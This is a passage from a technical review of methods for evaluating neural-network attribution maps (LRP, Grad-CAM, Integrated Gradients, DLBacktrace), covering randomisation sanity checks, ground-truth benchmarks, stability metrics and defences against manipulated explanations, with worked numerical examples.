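Filling the gap with realistic content from a generative model has a different drawback, because the model may put back the feature that the test removed. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and an attribution correctly highlights the snow. The test removes the snow, but the generative model paints in more. The prediction stays the same, so the attribution gets a poor score.

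Picard and colleagues propose computing an "empty" image for each network. They optimise an image so that activations in the network's second-to-last layer are as close to zero as possible, while keeping the mix of coarse and fine detail found in ordinary photographs. Replacing pixels with those of this image removed information more efficiently than the fixed replacements, while staying closer to the training data.

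The optimisation may not find the best image, and the results look very different across networks. The basic LRP rule also uses zero activation as its reference in hidden layers, so this replacement could favour LRP. Picard and colleagues show that their image is a better compromise between the two requirements, but they have no independent way to check whether it ranks the methods correctly.

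## Whether attributions depend on the model and find known answers

Picard and colleagues showed that the outcome of a removal test depends on what replaces the removed features. Two other kinds of experiment need no replacement. In one, researchers swap the network's trained weights for random ones and check whether the attribution changes. In the other, they build images where they know which object the network needs, and check whether the relevance falls on that object.

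### Randomising the weights

An edge detector is a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It involves no neural network, yet its output can look much like an attribution. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, concluded that people cannot judge an attribution by eye and proposed the parameter randomisation test:

1. Compute the attribution for an image with the trained network.
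2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the attribution again.
3. Continue downward, layer by layer, until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new attribution is to the original.

If randomising a network's weights doesn't change an attribution, the attribution cannot help anyone debug the network. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised single layers and left the others intact. They used an Inception v3 network for photographs, which they randomised in 17 stages, and smaller networks for digits and clothing.

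The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass, hardly changed.

For gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between signed scores and the original attribution fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The correlation stayed high for absolute scores, and the outline of a bird remained visible after many stages, because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose three pixels have values of 0, 1 and 10. Gradients of 0.5, −0.8 and 0.6 give them scores of 0, −0.8 and 6. New random gradients of −0.7, 0.4 and −0.9 give 0, 0.4 and −9. The nonzero scores have changed sign, but the pixels keep the same order by absolute size.

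Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP, but its basic rule equals gradient × input in ReLU networks, so an LRP heatmap that shows only absolute relevance would have the same problem. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training examples. Gradient × input still traced the shape of the digit, so a person could have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation, even though the network had learned nothing general.

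*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports the same effect for LRP on VGG16, where the structure of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network were randomised. A variant in which the classes compete for each pixel removed much of this effect.

### Why positive-only rules lose track of the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, ran the test on many backward methods, using 200 photographs with VGG16 and ResNet50. Attributions from the z-plus rule and related methods stayed almost identical even after randomisation had reached the convolutional layers, while those from the basic LRP rule, DeepLIFT and the gradient methods changed.

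They then kept the trained weights and changed the class being explained. On one photograph, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly indistinguishable. If a bank's explanations of "approve" and "reject" matched in this way, they would not show why the model chose one over the other.

The cause lies in how the z-plus rule divides relevance. In each layer, the rule gives every unit a list of shares for the units below, and no share is negative. Suppose each layer has two units, A and B. A passes 70% of its relevance to the A below and 30% to the B below, while B passes 40% to A and 60% to B. As a matrix, with one column for each upper unit, the shares are:

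| | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|
| To A | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| To B | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Passing relevance through several layers means multiplying by this matrix several times. An explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance at A, and an explanation of "dog" starts with all of it at B.

| Layers passed | "Cat": A and B | "Dog": A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 0.700 and 0.300 | 0.400 and 0.600 |
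| 2 | 0.610 and 0.390 | 0.520 and 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.583 and 0.417 | 0.556 and 0.444 |
| 5 | 0.572 and 0.428 | 0.570 and 0.430 |

Every layer averages the same two columns, so the result lies between them, and each further layer narrows the gap to 30% of its previous size. After ten layers the explanations differ by about 0.000006. Sixt and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix turns every starting list into a multiple of one fixed list, so the top layers can change only the overall scale of the map. Convolutional layers converge more slowly because each unit passes relevance only to a small patch.

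Negative shares can prevent this convergence. Suppose A passes +2 times its relevance to A and −1 times its relevance to B, and B does the reverse. Relevance is still conserved because the shares sum to 1. After one layer "cat" is at (2, −1) and "dog" at (−1, 2), and after two layers they are at (5, −4) and (−4, 5). The classes move apart, but the numbers grow, so the maps become speckled. Sixt and colleagues saw this trade-off in the alpha-beta rule, which stopped converging only at settings that made its maps noisy.

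Sixt and colleagues measured convergence directly by placing two random lists of relevance at the top of a network, passing both down, and computing the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Every modified backward method except the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99 in at least one network. These included the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, which the theorem does not cover because it has some negative shares. With the z-plus rule, the median similarity was above 0.999999 in a network of only six layers. DeepLIFT began to converge when they stopped its positive and negative relevance from mixing, which is good evidence that this mixing prevents convergence.

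Composite rules only partly helped. Sixt and colleagues used the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG16 the attribution responded to randomisation, but mostly whole areas of the map became stronger or weaker, while the fine detail inside each area stayed the same. On ResNet50 the convergence remained. They did not test composites that use the gamma rule, which keeps many negative shares when gamma is small and might do better.

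Sixt and colleagues did not examine DLBacktrace, but the theorem is relevant to it too. Its default mode with the absolute total divides relevance into non-negative shares, so this mode should also converge in a deep stack of ordinary layers. The developers report figures labelled "MPRT", probably from a randomisation test, but their loan network had only four layers, so these figures cannot show what happens in a network with fifty.

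### The case against the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped to develop LRP, defend the methods that scored badly under randomisation in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They first show that another test ranks the methods differently. In each of 1,000 photographs, they replaced the 30 patches that a method rated most relevant with blurred copies and recorded the drop in the prediction. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, although Guided Backpropagation had done much worse than all three under randomisation.

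They trace part of the contradiction to the similarity measure. Researchers often compare maps with SSIM, the structural similarity index, which works patch by patch. One of its factors is

(2 × covariance + C) ÷ (variance of patch 1 + variance of patch 2 + C)

where C is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero. If each has a variance of 1 and C is 0.01, the factor is about 0.005, which counts as an almost perfect result because the test rewards low similarity. A program that ignored the network and returned fresh random noise would therefore pass with one of the best scores. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave somewhat like noise, which gives gradient methods an unearned advantage.

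Randomising a network from the top leaves its lower layers unchanged, so anything those layers filter out still cannot affect the output. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of VGG16 and randomised the rest five times. Under LRP, a lake surface and a lawn stayed irrelevant each time, while a flagstick and the outline of a fish stayed relevant.

Strongly active units also tend to keep their influence when weights are randomised. If one unit is ten times as active as another and both receive random weights from the same normal distribution centred on zero, Binder and colleagues' formula implies that the weaker unit has only about a 6% chance of making the larger contribution in absolute value. Skip connections preserve even more, because they carry activations around the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet34, the scores for the 1,000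 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful attribution should stay similar too.

They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation has any effect on an attribution, but should not be used to rank methods that pass. This is a persuasive criticism of rankings by SSIM. It does not address the comparison of the cat and the spaniel, which involved no randomisation, or the convergence proof, which does not depend on SSIM.

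*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* adds that the tasks in the original experiments confound the results, so a method may seem insensitive to the model because of the task. For example, if a photograph contains one object on an empty background, two quite different networks may both depend on that object.

The original procedure is still used despite these objections. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, a vision transformer designed to be interpretable, and takes the low similarity after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Low similarity does not establish this, because random noise would score just as well.

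At the other extreme, Sarpong and Commey say that backward methods with modified rules commonly fail this kind of test, and they give Guided Backpropagation as their example. The criticism also applies to the z-plus rule, but not to the basic LRP rule.

### Repairing the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two replacements. One of them, Smooth MPRT, reduces the advantage of noisy methods. It averages the attributions over several slightly noisy copies of the image, typically 50, then compares the averages for the trained and randomised networks. They also randomised the layers from the bottom up, so that no trained features could pass into random layers.

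Smoothing made the gradient methods look much worse but hardly affected z-plus or Guided Backpropagation. The largest difference in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet18. Noise therefore explained some of the gap that Adebayo and colleagues had found, but most of it remained.

Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of maps. It measures the complexity of an attribution by sorting the relevance values into bins and computing the entropy of the resulting histogram, then compares the trained network with a fully random one:

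score = (complexity after − complexity before) ÷ complexity before

A rise from 2 to 2.5 gives a score of 0.25. The reasoning is that a random network has no clear evidence for any class, so its explanation should be less orderly. An attribution made of pure noise is equally disorderly before and after the network is randomized, so it scores about zero. But a histogram does not record where the values are, so an attribution that moved from the dog to the grass without changing its mix of values would also score zero.

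Hedström and colleagues compared ten attribution methods and a random attribution on two networks for photographs and two for small images. The rankings changed greatly between the original test and Efficient MPRT, and Guided Backpropagation moved above the gradient methods that had outperformed it in 2018. No method scored best in every setting, and in some settings the epsilon rule, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad scored slightly below the random attribution. But every method's attributions changed to some degree when the weights changed, so all the methods pass the yes-or-no version of the test that Binder and colleagues recommend.

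Smooth MPRT and Efficient MPRT are only a little more reliable than the original test. Hedström and colleagues checked whether each test gave steady results under slight disturbances and different results under severe ones, and combined these checks into a score from 0 to 1. Averaged over their sixteen settings, the original test scored 0.61, Smooth MPRT 0.62 and Efficient MPRT 0.65. A claim that one LRP rule's attributions depend on the model more than another's should not rest on any of these tests alone.

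*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that Infidelity rose sharply once the second or third layer of an image network was random, while Max-Sensitivity stayed almost unchanged. Attributions can evidently be just as steady when the network is useless, so Max-Sensitivity is a weak test of whether they depend on the model.

### A newer account of the modified rules

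The convergence theorem explains why some maps do not depend on the class, but not why they look so much like the photograph. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) explains the resemblance by arguing that filtering out negative values during the backward pass aligns the map with the input. It interprets the maps as showing which input information the network used, not as scores for the inputs.

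A small example shows how such alignment can arise. Leaving biases aside, a ReLU unit is active only if its weights match the input, in the sense that the sum of weight × input is positive. For the input (2, 1), units with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have sums of 3 and 1, so both are active. The backward pass multiplies each unit's weights by the signal that reaches it and adds them up:

- With signals of 1 and 2, the map is (3, −1), and its match with the input is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5.
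- With signals of 1 and −3, the map is (−2, 4), and its match is −4 + 4 = 0.

If a rule removes the negative signals, only positive mixtures of weights remain. When the weights match the input, a positive mixture of them must match it too, even if the weights are random. Guided Backpropagation therefore recovers something like the input image regardless of what the network has learned.

This reading makes the maps less puzzling and may explain why, as the 2025 paper notes, modified backward methods have succeeded in exposing spurious correlations. A map of the information a network uses can show that the network relied on a watermark. But LRP's rules define relevance as a share of the score for one class. If a z-plus map shows only which parts of the image the network used, a value of 3 for one pixel and 1 for another does not mean the first contributed three times as much to "cat".

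The 2025 paper criticizes earlier theories for describing known behaviour without predicting anything new. Its own account suggests that users should find positive-only maps better at showing where the evidence is than which answer it supports.

### Scenes with a known answer

Testing that prediction requires images where the location of the evidence is known, which is rarely true of photographs. A network may recognise sheep by the green hills around them, and an attribution that correctly highlighted the hills would then miss the sheep. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) avoids this problem by using computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects, placed at random on a plain grey surface. The objects vary in shape, size, colour and material.

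The network receives a scene and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and chooses among 28 possible answers. The program that generated the scene can produce an exact mask of the sphere's pixels, which are the correct region. The benchmark has 10,000 scenes, 39,761 simple questions about single objects and 100,000 complex ones that involve counting, comparing or locating objects. Arras and colleagues trained the network on separate scenes of the same type and did not alter its weights or remove any pixels during the test.

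They measure accuracy in two ways:

- **Rank accuracy:** if the mask contains 400 pixels, take the 400 pixels with the highest relevance and count the share that lie inside the mask.
- **Mass accuracy:** divide the relevance inside the mask by the total relevance in the image.

A random ranking would have a rank accuracy equal to the small fraction of the image that the object covers. Arras and colleagues compared ten attribution methods, including LRP, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and Excitation Backprop, and some of their findings contradicted earlier comparisons.

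The scores Arras and colleagues report are best cases. They tried several settings of each attribution method and ten ways of merging each pixel's three attribution values, one per colour, then reported whichever combination scored highest on the benchmark itself. They acknowledge that an ordinary user has no known answers to guide this choice. The procedure may have favoured LRP, which has more rules to choose from than Integrated Gradients. Arras and colleagues work at the institute where much of LRP was developed.

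Excitation Backprop uses the z-plus rule, and its maps can pick out the cyan sphere among ten objects in CLEVR-XAI even if z-plus maps barely depend on the class being explained. Sixt and colleagues kept the image and the activations fixed and changed only the class to be explained. In CLEVR-XAI, a new question changes the activations inside the network, and the z-plus shares depend on those activations. The map can therefore move from the sphere to a cube when the question changes, even if the maps for the answers "metal" and "rubber" to one question are identical.

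CLEVR-XAI tests explanations only of the answer that the network gave, so it would not detect this failure. A positive-only rule could score well by locating the evidence without distinguishing which answer it favours. To test both abilities, a benchmark would also have to require methods to identify evidence against the wrong answers, which the masks do not mark. The merging step also removes the signs of the relevance.

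### What a planted answer can establish

A mask marks where the information is, which may differ from what the network used. To find the tiny cyan sphere, a network may have to rule out the large cyan sphere. An attribution that accurately highlighted the large sphere for this reason would score lower, because the mask treats it as the wrong object. For complex questions, Arras and colleagues had to define three masks, from strict to generous, because there was no single way to decide which objects were relevant.

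The same difficulty arises with tabular data, even when the model is simple enough to understand by inspection. Suppose a model estimates a person's weight by subtracting the weight of their clothes, in one column, from a scale reading, in another. If the reading is 75 kilograms and the clothes weigh 3 kilograms, the estimate is 72. The weight of the clothes alone doesn't indicate how heavy the person is, so a benchmark designer might mark the reading as the only column that should receive attribution. The basic LRP rule attributes 75 to the reading and −3 to the clothes, and the benchmark would count the −3 as an error even though the model did subtract the clothes' weight.

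Sixt and colleagues mention earlier work in which LRP gave "incorrect explanations for linear models" whose inputs contained noise. That criticism is fair if a scientist wants to know which measurements carry information about the person, because the relevance of the clothes is then misleading, but the same relevance is correct for an engineer who wants to know what the model computed.

The closest equivalent for text is the question-answering test that Lee and Millan Arias ran on DynamicLRP, in which human annotators marked the correct words in ordinary passages. The rest of a passage may still have been relevant to the model, whereas the grey surface in CLEVR-XAI carries no information by design.

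A test with a known answer is most informative when a method fails. If a network answers correctly across thousands of scenes but an attribution misses the only object that could determine the answer, the attribution is almost certainly wrong. Success shows only that the method can find concentrated evidence in a particular network trained on clean scenes. A credit-scoring model may use forty overlapping columns, and a photograph classifier may combine an animal's fur with its surroundings. In those cases the right attribution has no sharp boundary, and a method that finds a sphere on a grey surface may still distribute relevance badly among the inputs.

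## Stability and resistance to manipulation

A method that finds the right object in a test scene may still give a different answer after a trivial change to the image or the network. Sengupta and colleagues claim that DLBacktrace is more stable and more resistant to manipulation because it needs no altered inputs. "Stable" can mean four different things:

- **Repeatability:** a second run on the same input and the same model returns the same attribution.
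- **Noise stability:** small random changes to the input usually change the attribution only a little.
- **Worst-case stability:** no small change to the input, however carefully somebody chooses it, changes the attribution much.
- **Model stability:** the attribution changes little when somebody alters the model but leaves its predictions nearly the same.

LRP and DLBacktrace are deterministic, but this guarantees only that their results are repeatable. In the intrusion-detection tests, LRP returned the same top features for a single record on every run. SHAP scores, by contrast, can vary between analyses. *RoSHAP* (2026) treats them as random quantities, repeats the analysis on resampled data (50 times in one image test), and favours features whose scores are consistently strong.

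A faithful attribution should change when the model comes to rely on different features, so it is not always desirable for attributions to stay stable when the model changes. A change in the attribution is clearly a fault only if the model still uses its inputs in the same way.

### Measuring the largest change

The usual measure of how an attribution responds to small input changes is Max-Sensitivity. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as the largest distance between the original attribution and the attribution of any input within a chosen radius:

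Max-Sensitivity = maximum of ‖attribution of altered input − attribution of original input‖

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, usually the square root of the sum of their squares. Nobody can check every nearby input, so Yeh and colleagues estimate the maximum from a random sample.

As an example, the table shows the basic LRP rule, with the bias in the denominator, applied to four versions of the loan applicant who earns $30,000 and owes $50,000. Their debts differ by at most $100.

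| Debt | Relevance of income | Relevance of debt | Change from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 (original) | 18 | −15 | |
| $49,900 | 18 | −14.970 | 0.030 |
| $49,950 | 18 | −14.985 | 0.015 |
| $50,050 | 18 | −35.035 | 20.035 |
| $50,100 | 18 | −35.070 | 20.070 |

The estimated Max-Sensitivity is 20.07. The same changes in debt would give only 0.03 for an applicant who owes $20,000, so the same method can be stable for one customer and unstable for another.

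An average can hide such jumps. If only one of 100 copies crossed the $50,000 threshold, the average change would be about 0.2, but the largest would still be 20. For this reason, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) recommends reporting the maximum as well as the average, especially where the stakes are high.

Random sampling can miss the jumps too. If the attribution jumps in 1% of the neighbourhood, ten random copies will all miss that region about 90% of the time. With 200 copies, the default in the evaluation toolkit Quantus, the chance is still 13%. A low estimate is evidence of noise stability but weak evidence of worst-case stability, because a deliberate search could find a jump that random sampling missed.

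### How rescaling can make the score explode

Max-Sensitivity depends on the scale of the attribution, so DLBacktrace's choice of starting relevance affects it. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that this dependence on scale makes methods hard to compare, because their attributions can have different ranges and magnitudes.

Software packages deal with this in different ways. Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, divides the change by the size of the original attribution. BEExAI, an evaluation package, divides it by the size of the input change and multiplies the result by 100. Another package, attribench, first divides each attribution by its largest absolute value. Applied to the four copies of the loan applicant, these choices give very different scores:

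| Rescaling | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 20.07 |
| Divide by the size of the original attribution | 0.86 |
| Divide by the size of the input change, then multiply by 100 | 400,700 |
| Divide each attribution by its largest absolute value | 0.51 |

Dividing by the original attribution fails when that attribution is close to zero. In an extreme case, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the basic rule gives x a relevance of zero at x = 1.01 and 0.99 at x = 0.99. If the original input is 1.01, dividing the change in relevance by zero gives infinity. If the original relevance were 0.001, the score would be about 1,000. The same division may explain the infinite values that the DLBacktrace paper excludes from its averages for the gradient methods.

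Dividing by the input change can also make the score extremely large. The loan applicant's attribution jumps by about 20 even if the debt rises by a single cent, which would give a score of about two billion. Yeh and colleagues used the largest change in attribution instead, because the ratio can grow without limit in ReLU networks, whereas the largest change stays finite as long as the attributions do. Scores from different packages are therefore not comparable, and a published score means little unless it is reported with the radius, the number of samples and the rescaling.

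### Why the lowest score is not the best

An explanation that never changes has a Max-Sensitivity of zero, which is a perfect score. A program that gave every applicant +9 for income and +3 for debt would get this score without using the model.

Some instability also comes from the model itself. Each extra $10,000 of debt lowers the applicant's score by 3 points below $50,000 and by 7 points above it, so an attribution based on this slope must change at the threshold. The basic rule multiplies the slope by the whole debt, so a difference of 4 points per $10,000 becomes a jump of 20 points at $50,000.

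In Yeh and colleagues' tests, a method could do very well on faithfulness and badly on stability. On ordinary photographs, the explanation they had optimised to predict the effect of removing square patches had the lowest Infidelity, 0.04, which is unsurprising because the test removed square patches too. But it was the least stable, with the highest Max-Sensitivity, 1.33, compared with 0.93 for Integrated Gradients.

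Extreme instability counts against faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues prove that if an explanation changes much faster than the model's output around some input, its Infidelity must be large at some nearby point. The ideal attribution should therefore change about as much as the model's behaviour does, so neither zero sensitivity nor the lowest sensitivity score identifies it.

### Adding a constant to the input

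In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, adjusting the first-layer biases to cancel the shift. The two networks had the same weights, activations and accuracy (98.3%), so Kindermans and colleagues argue that the networks' attributions should also match, a requirement they call *input invariance*.

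Centring the loan data was a shift of this kind, and it changed the basic rule's attribution. A shift can also hide negative evidence. In the small network used to compare the LRP rules, subtracting 1 from both inputs and adjusting the biases leaves the output at 4 but changes the basic rule's attribution from (5, −1) to (2.5, 0), so x2 no longer appears to count against the score.

Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed the test. Gradient × input failed, as did LRP in the version Kindermans and colleagues tested, which measures every input from zero. Integrated Gradients failed with a baseline of zeros but passed with a black image as the baseline, because the value for black shifted along with the pixels. It failed with the black baseline too when the shift differed from pixel to pixel.

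The result does not apply to every LRP rule. A shift cannot affect the w² rule, which ignores pixel values. The bounded-pixel rule still gives (2, 2) for the small network if the pixel limits shift with the data. Composite rules that use the bounded-pixel rule in the first layer should therefore pass if the software has the correct limits for every pixel.

Averaging attributions over noisy copies of the input does not fix a method that fails, because every copy contains the same shift. Kindermans and colleagues found that SmoothGrad passed or failed their tests according to whether the method it averaged did. Normalising the data before computing the attribution would undo a known shift, but they warn that this might not work for other transformations. PatternAttribution, a backward method that takes its reference from how the data vary, passed all their tests, but it needs the training data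 as well as the network, so it loses some of the simplicity that makes LRP attractive.

### What doing without perturbations protects against

Backward methods avoid the deception that works on LIME and SHAP, because they do not run the model on altered inputs that look unlike real data. An attacker could still manipulate their explanations by changing the real input or the model. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) found that barely visible changes to an image could drastically change its LRP map while the classification stayed the same. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) found that retraining could also change LRP maps while accuracy fell by only about one or two percentage points. Neither study tested DLBacktrace, so there is no direct evidence of how it would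 fare.

LIME and SHAP can also be protected against deception while still using perturbations. In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) built a defence that detected deceptive models on several real datasets and recovered the features the models' owners had hidden. It works with LIME and SHAP and needs only the model's outputs, so an auditor can use it without seeing the weights.

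The remaining ways to manipulate an explanation involve different people. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, note that a lender might want to hide its use of a discriminatory feature, while an applicant might want to make it look as if the lender used one. A regulator may be unable to detect manipulation even with access to the weights. Heo and colleagues point out that someone who receives only the altered model has no original explanation to compare with, unless the owner also discloses the earlier model or the training data.

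### The curvature bound

Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) also propose a theory of why small input changes can have such large effects. Inputs with the same score form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is perpendicular to this surface. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot, even though the score stays the same.

Suppose the inputs with equal scores form a circle. A step of length 1 along the circle turns the perpendicular by about 6 degrees if the radius is 10, and by about 57 degrees if the radius is 1. Curvature is one divided by the radius, so it is ten times as large on the smaller circle.

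The theorem turns this picture into a limit on the change:

change in normalised gradient ≤ largest curvature × distance along the surface ≤ β × C × distance along the surface

The normalised gradient is the gradient divided by its own length, so only its direction matters. C is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The theorem covers networks that use softplus, a rounded version of ReLU:

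softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^(βz)) ÷ β

A large β makes the curve almost identical to ReLU, and a small β rounds off the corner. The proof has three main steps:

1. The slope of softplus changes by at most β/4 per unit of z. Together with the sizes of the weights, this limits how fast the network's gradient can change.
2. If the gradient never becomes shorter than some minimum length, a limit on its rate of change is also a limit on the curvature.
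3. Adding up the largest possible turn at every point along the path gives the total.

For a ReLU network, β is effectively infinite, so the bound sets no limit. This fits the loan example, where the slope for debt changes abruptly at $50,000. Even for softplus, the bound may be too loose to be useful for a particular image. Dombrowski and colleagues do not calculate C for a real network, and the distance between two similar images along a curved surface can be much longer than the straight line between them.

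The theorem does not cover LRP. A map from the z-plus rule is generally not perpendicular to the surface of equal scores, so the surface's curvature does not limit how fast the map can change. Dombrowski and colleagues write that their experiments "strongly suggest" that similar results should hold for propagation-based methods, but they leave the proof to future work.

### Smoothing the activation function

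Dombrowski and colleagues used the bound to design a simple defence. They keep the original ReLU network for the prediction but replace ReLU with softplus when they compute the explanation. Setting the softplus parameter β to about 1 worked well in practice.

For the lender's heavy-debt unit, an extra $100 above $50,000 changes the ReLU slope from 0 to 1. With softplus, the slope goes from 0.500 to 0.525 if β is 10, and only to 0.5025 if β is 1. Satkiewicz and colleagues' softened pullbacks also switch units on gradually, and they share the drawback of assigning influence to units that were off.

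Smoothing helped LRP in the experiments, although the theorem does not cover LRP. As Dombrowski and colleagues lowered β, the LRP maps of manipulated images moved back toward the originals. In tests on 100 images, smoothed maps were harder to manipulate even when the manipulation accounted for the smoothing. This is good evidence that smoothing reduces the vulnerability rather than just hiding it, but stronger manipulations might still succeed.

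The result depends on the LRP rules. Dombrowski and colleagues used the z-plus rule, with the bounded-pixel rule in the first layer. The basic rule can become less stable when softplus replaces ReLU, because it divides a unit's output by the unit's sum, and softplus has a positive output even when the sum is zero. At a debt of $50,100, the heavy-debt unit's sum is 0.01, and its output is 0.70 with softplus (β = 1) but 0.01 with ReLU. The basic rule would assign debt a relevance of about −1,400 through this unit, compared with −20 in the ReLU network. At exactly $50,000, the rule would divide by zero.

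### Smoothing by adding noise

SmoothGrad reaches a similar result by averaging attributions over noisy copies of the input. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a single-layer network, averaging the gradient over a particular bell-shaped noise gives exactly the gradient of a softplus network. The two methods are not equivalent for deeper networks, but they produced similar-looking maps and similar protection against manipulation.

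In the loan example, averaging the basic rule's attribution over many copies of the applicant, whose debts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1,000, reduces a jump of 20 in the relevance of debt to a change of 0.8. The average relevance is −25.2 at $50,000, where about half the copies lie above the threshold, and −26.0 at $50,100. However, neither average matches the attribution of the actual applicant.

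Yeh and colleagues prove that averaging an attribution over surrounding inputs makes its Max-Sensitivity no worse than the average Max-Sensitivity of those inputs. Averaging therefore helps most when an attribution is erratic only in a few places. In their tests on photographs, it lowered Max-Sensitivity from 1.16 to 0.59 for gradient × input and from 0.93 to 0.48 for Integrated Gradients. Infidelity fell by only 0.01 in both cases. On small CIFAR-10 images, however, the Max-Sensitivity of gradient × input stayed at 1.15. These tests did not include LRP.

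They also prove that moderate smoothing lowers Infidelity under certain conditions, because averaging cancels errors in opposite directions. Too much smoothing would eventually average away real differences between inputs, leaving a nearly constant explanation that is useless.

Averaging explanations over noisy copies of the input reintroduces the perturbed inputs that layer-by-layer attribution avoids. A typical explanation needs 10 to 50 noisy copies and as many passes through the network, while smoothing the activation function needs only one forward and one backward pass. Averaging makes the explanation more stable to noise, but the result varies slightly between runs unless the software fixes the random seed.

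### Training flatter networks

A developer can instead change the network itself. In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues use the Hessian, a table of how fast each part of the gradient changes as each input changes. If its size never exceeds some maximum along a path between two inputs, then

change in gradient ≤ maximum size of the Hessian × length of the path

Unlike the 2019 theorem, this bound applies to the ordinary gradient and allows the output to change. It suggests three ways of training a network whose explanations change less:

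- **Weight decay** penalises large weights, which limits how sharply the network can bend.
- **Softplus activations** replace the corners of ReLU with curves.
- **A curvature penalty** adds the size of the Hessian to the quantity that training tries to reduce.

Calculating the full Hessian would require a backward pass for every pixel, so Dombrowski and colleagues estimate its size from one random direction per image, with a typical error of about 6%. They also extend the theory to ReLU networks, where the limit depends on the weights and on the number of corners along the path. Weight decay should therefore help ReLU networks as well.

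The idea was tested on CIFAR-10 by adding random noise to the images with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range. The table gives the average correlation between the explanations of the original and noisy images, so higher is better. The flatter network combined all three techniques.

| Explanation method | Ordinary network | Flatter network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
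| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

LRP was the most stable method in both networks, which supports the claim that some backward methods withstand noise well. But this version of LRP again used the z-plus rule, and the researchers summed absolute relevance over the colour channels. Sixt and colleagues found that z-plus maps barely respond to the class being explained, so part of LRP's stability may come from leaving out information that the other methods include.

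Flatter networks can be less accurate. The next table shows how different training choices affected accuracy and the stability of gradient explanations at the same noise level.

| Training | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 85.75% | 0.32 |
| ReLU, moderate weight decay | 88.63% | 0.45 |
| Softplus (β = 10), moderate weight decay | 88.84% | 0.49 |
| The same, with a weak curvature penalty | 88.24% | 0.73 |
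| The same, with a penalty 100 times stronger | 86.54% | 0.88 |
| The same, with a penalty 10,000 times stronger | 82.72% | 0.90 |

The weak curvature penalty gave the best trade-off, raising the correlation from 0.49 to 0.73 while lowering accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. The strongest penalty lowered accuracy by another 5.5 points and raised the correlation only to 0.90. Softplus alone contributed little at this β.

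These figures measure noise stability. The theory limits the worst case, but the experiment did not search for it. The approach also requires training a new network, so it cannot help someone who has to explain a model already in use. Because the developer controls the training, the approach offers no protection against a developer who wants the explanation to mislead.

### Certified attributions

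Experiments can show that an attribution method resists known manipulations, but covering untried ones requires a proof. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) provides this kind of proof for individual pixels. Earlier certificates usually gave one similarity score for a whole image, which doesn't show users which parts of the attribution map to trust.

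The method works with any attribution method, including LRP:

1. Add random noise to the image 100 times and compute an attribution for each noisy copy.
2. In each attribution, mark the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. For each pixel, check whether the same label would appear in more than 75% of all possible noisy copies. If the sample supports this with enough confidence, certify the label. Otherwise, leave the pixel without a label.

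The guarantee follows from how much the noise around two similar images overlaps. With noise of standard deviation 0.15, moving the image by a distance of 0.10 can reduce a 75% majority to 50% at worst. The certified label therefore remains the majority label for every image within that distance:

certified radius = noise level × 0.674 = 0.15 × 0.674 = 0.10

The factor 0.674 is the point below which 75% of a standard bell curve lies. Because the method estimates the majority from a sample, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. For one pixel considered alone, 89 of the 100 copies would have to agree.

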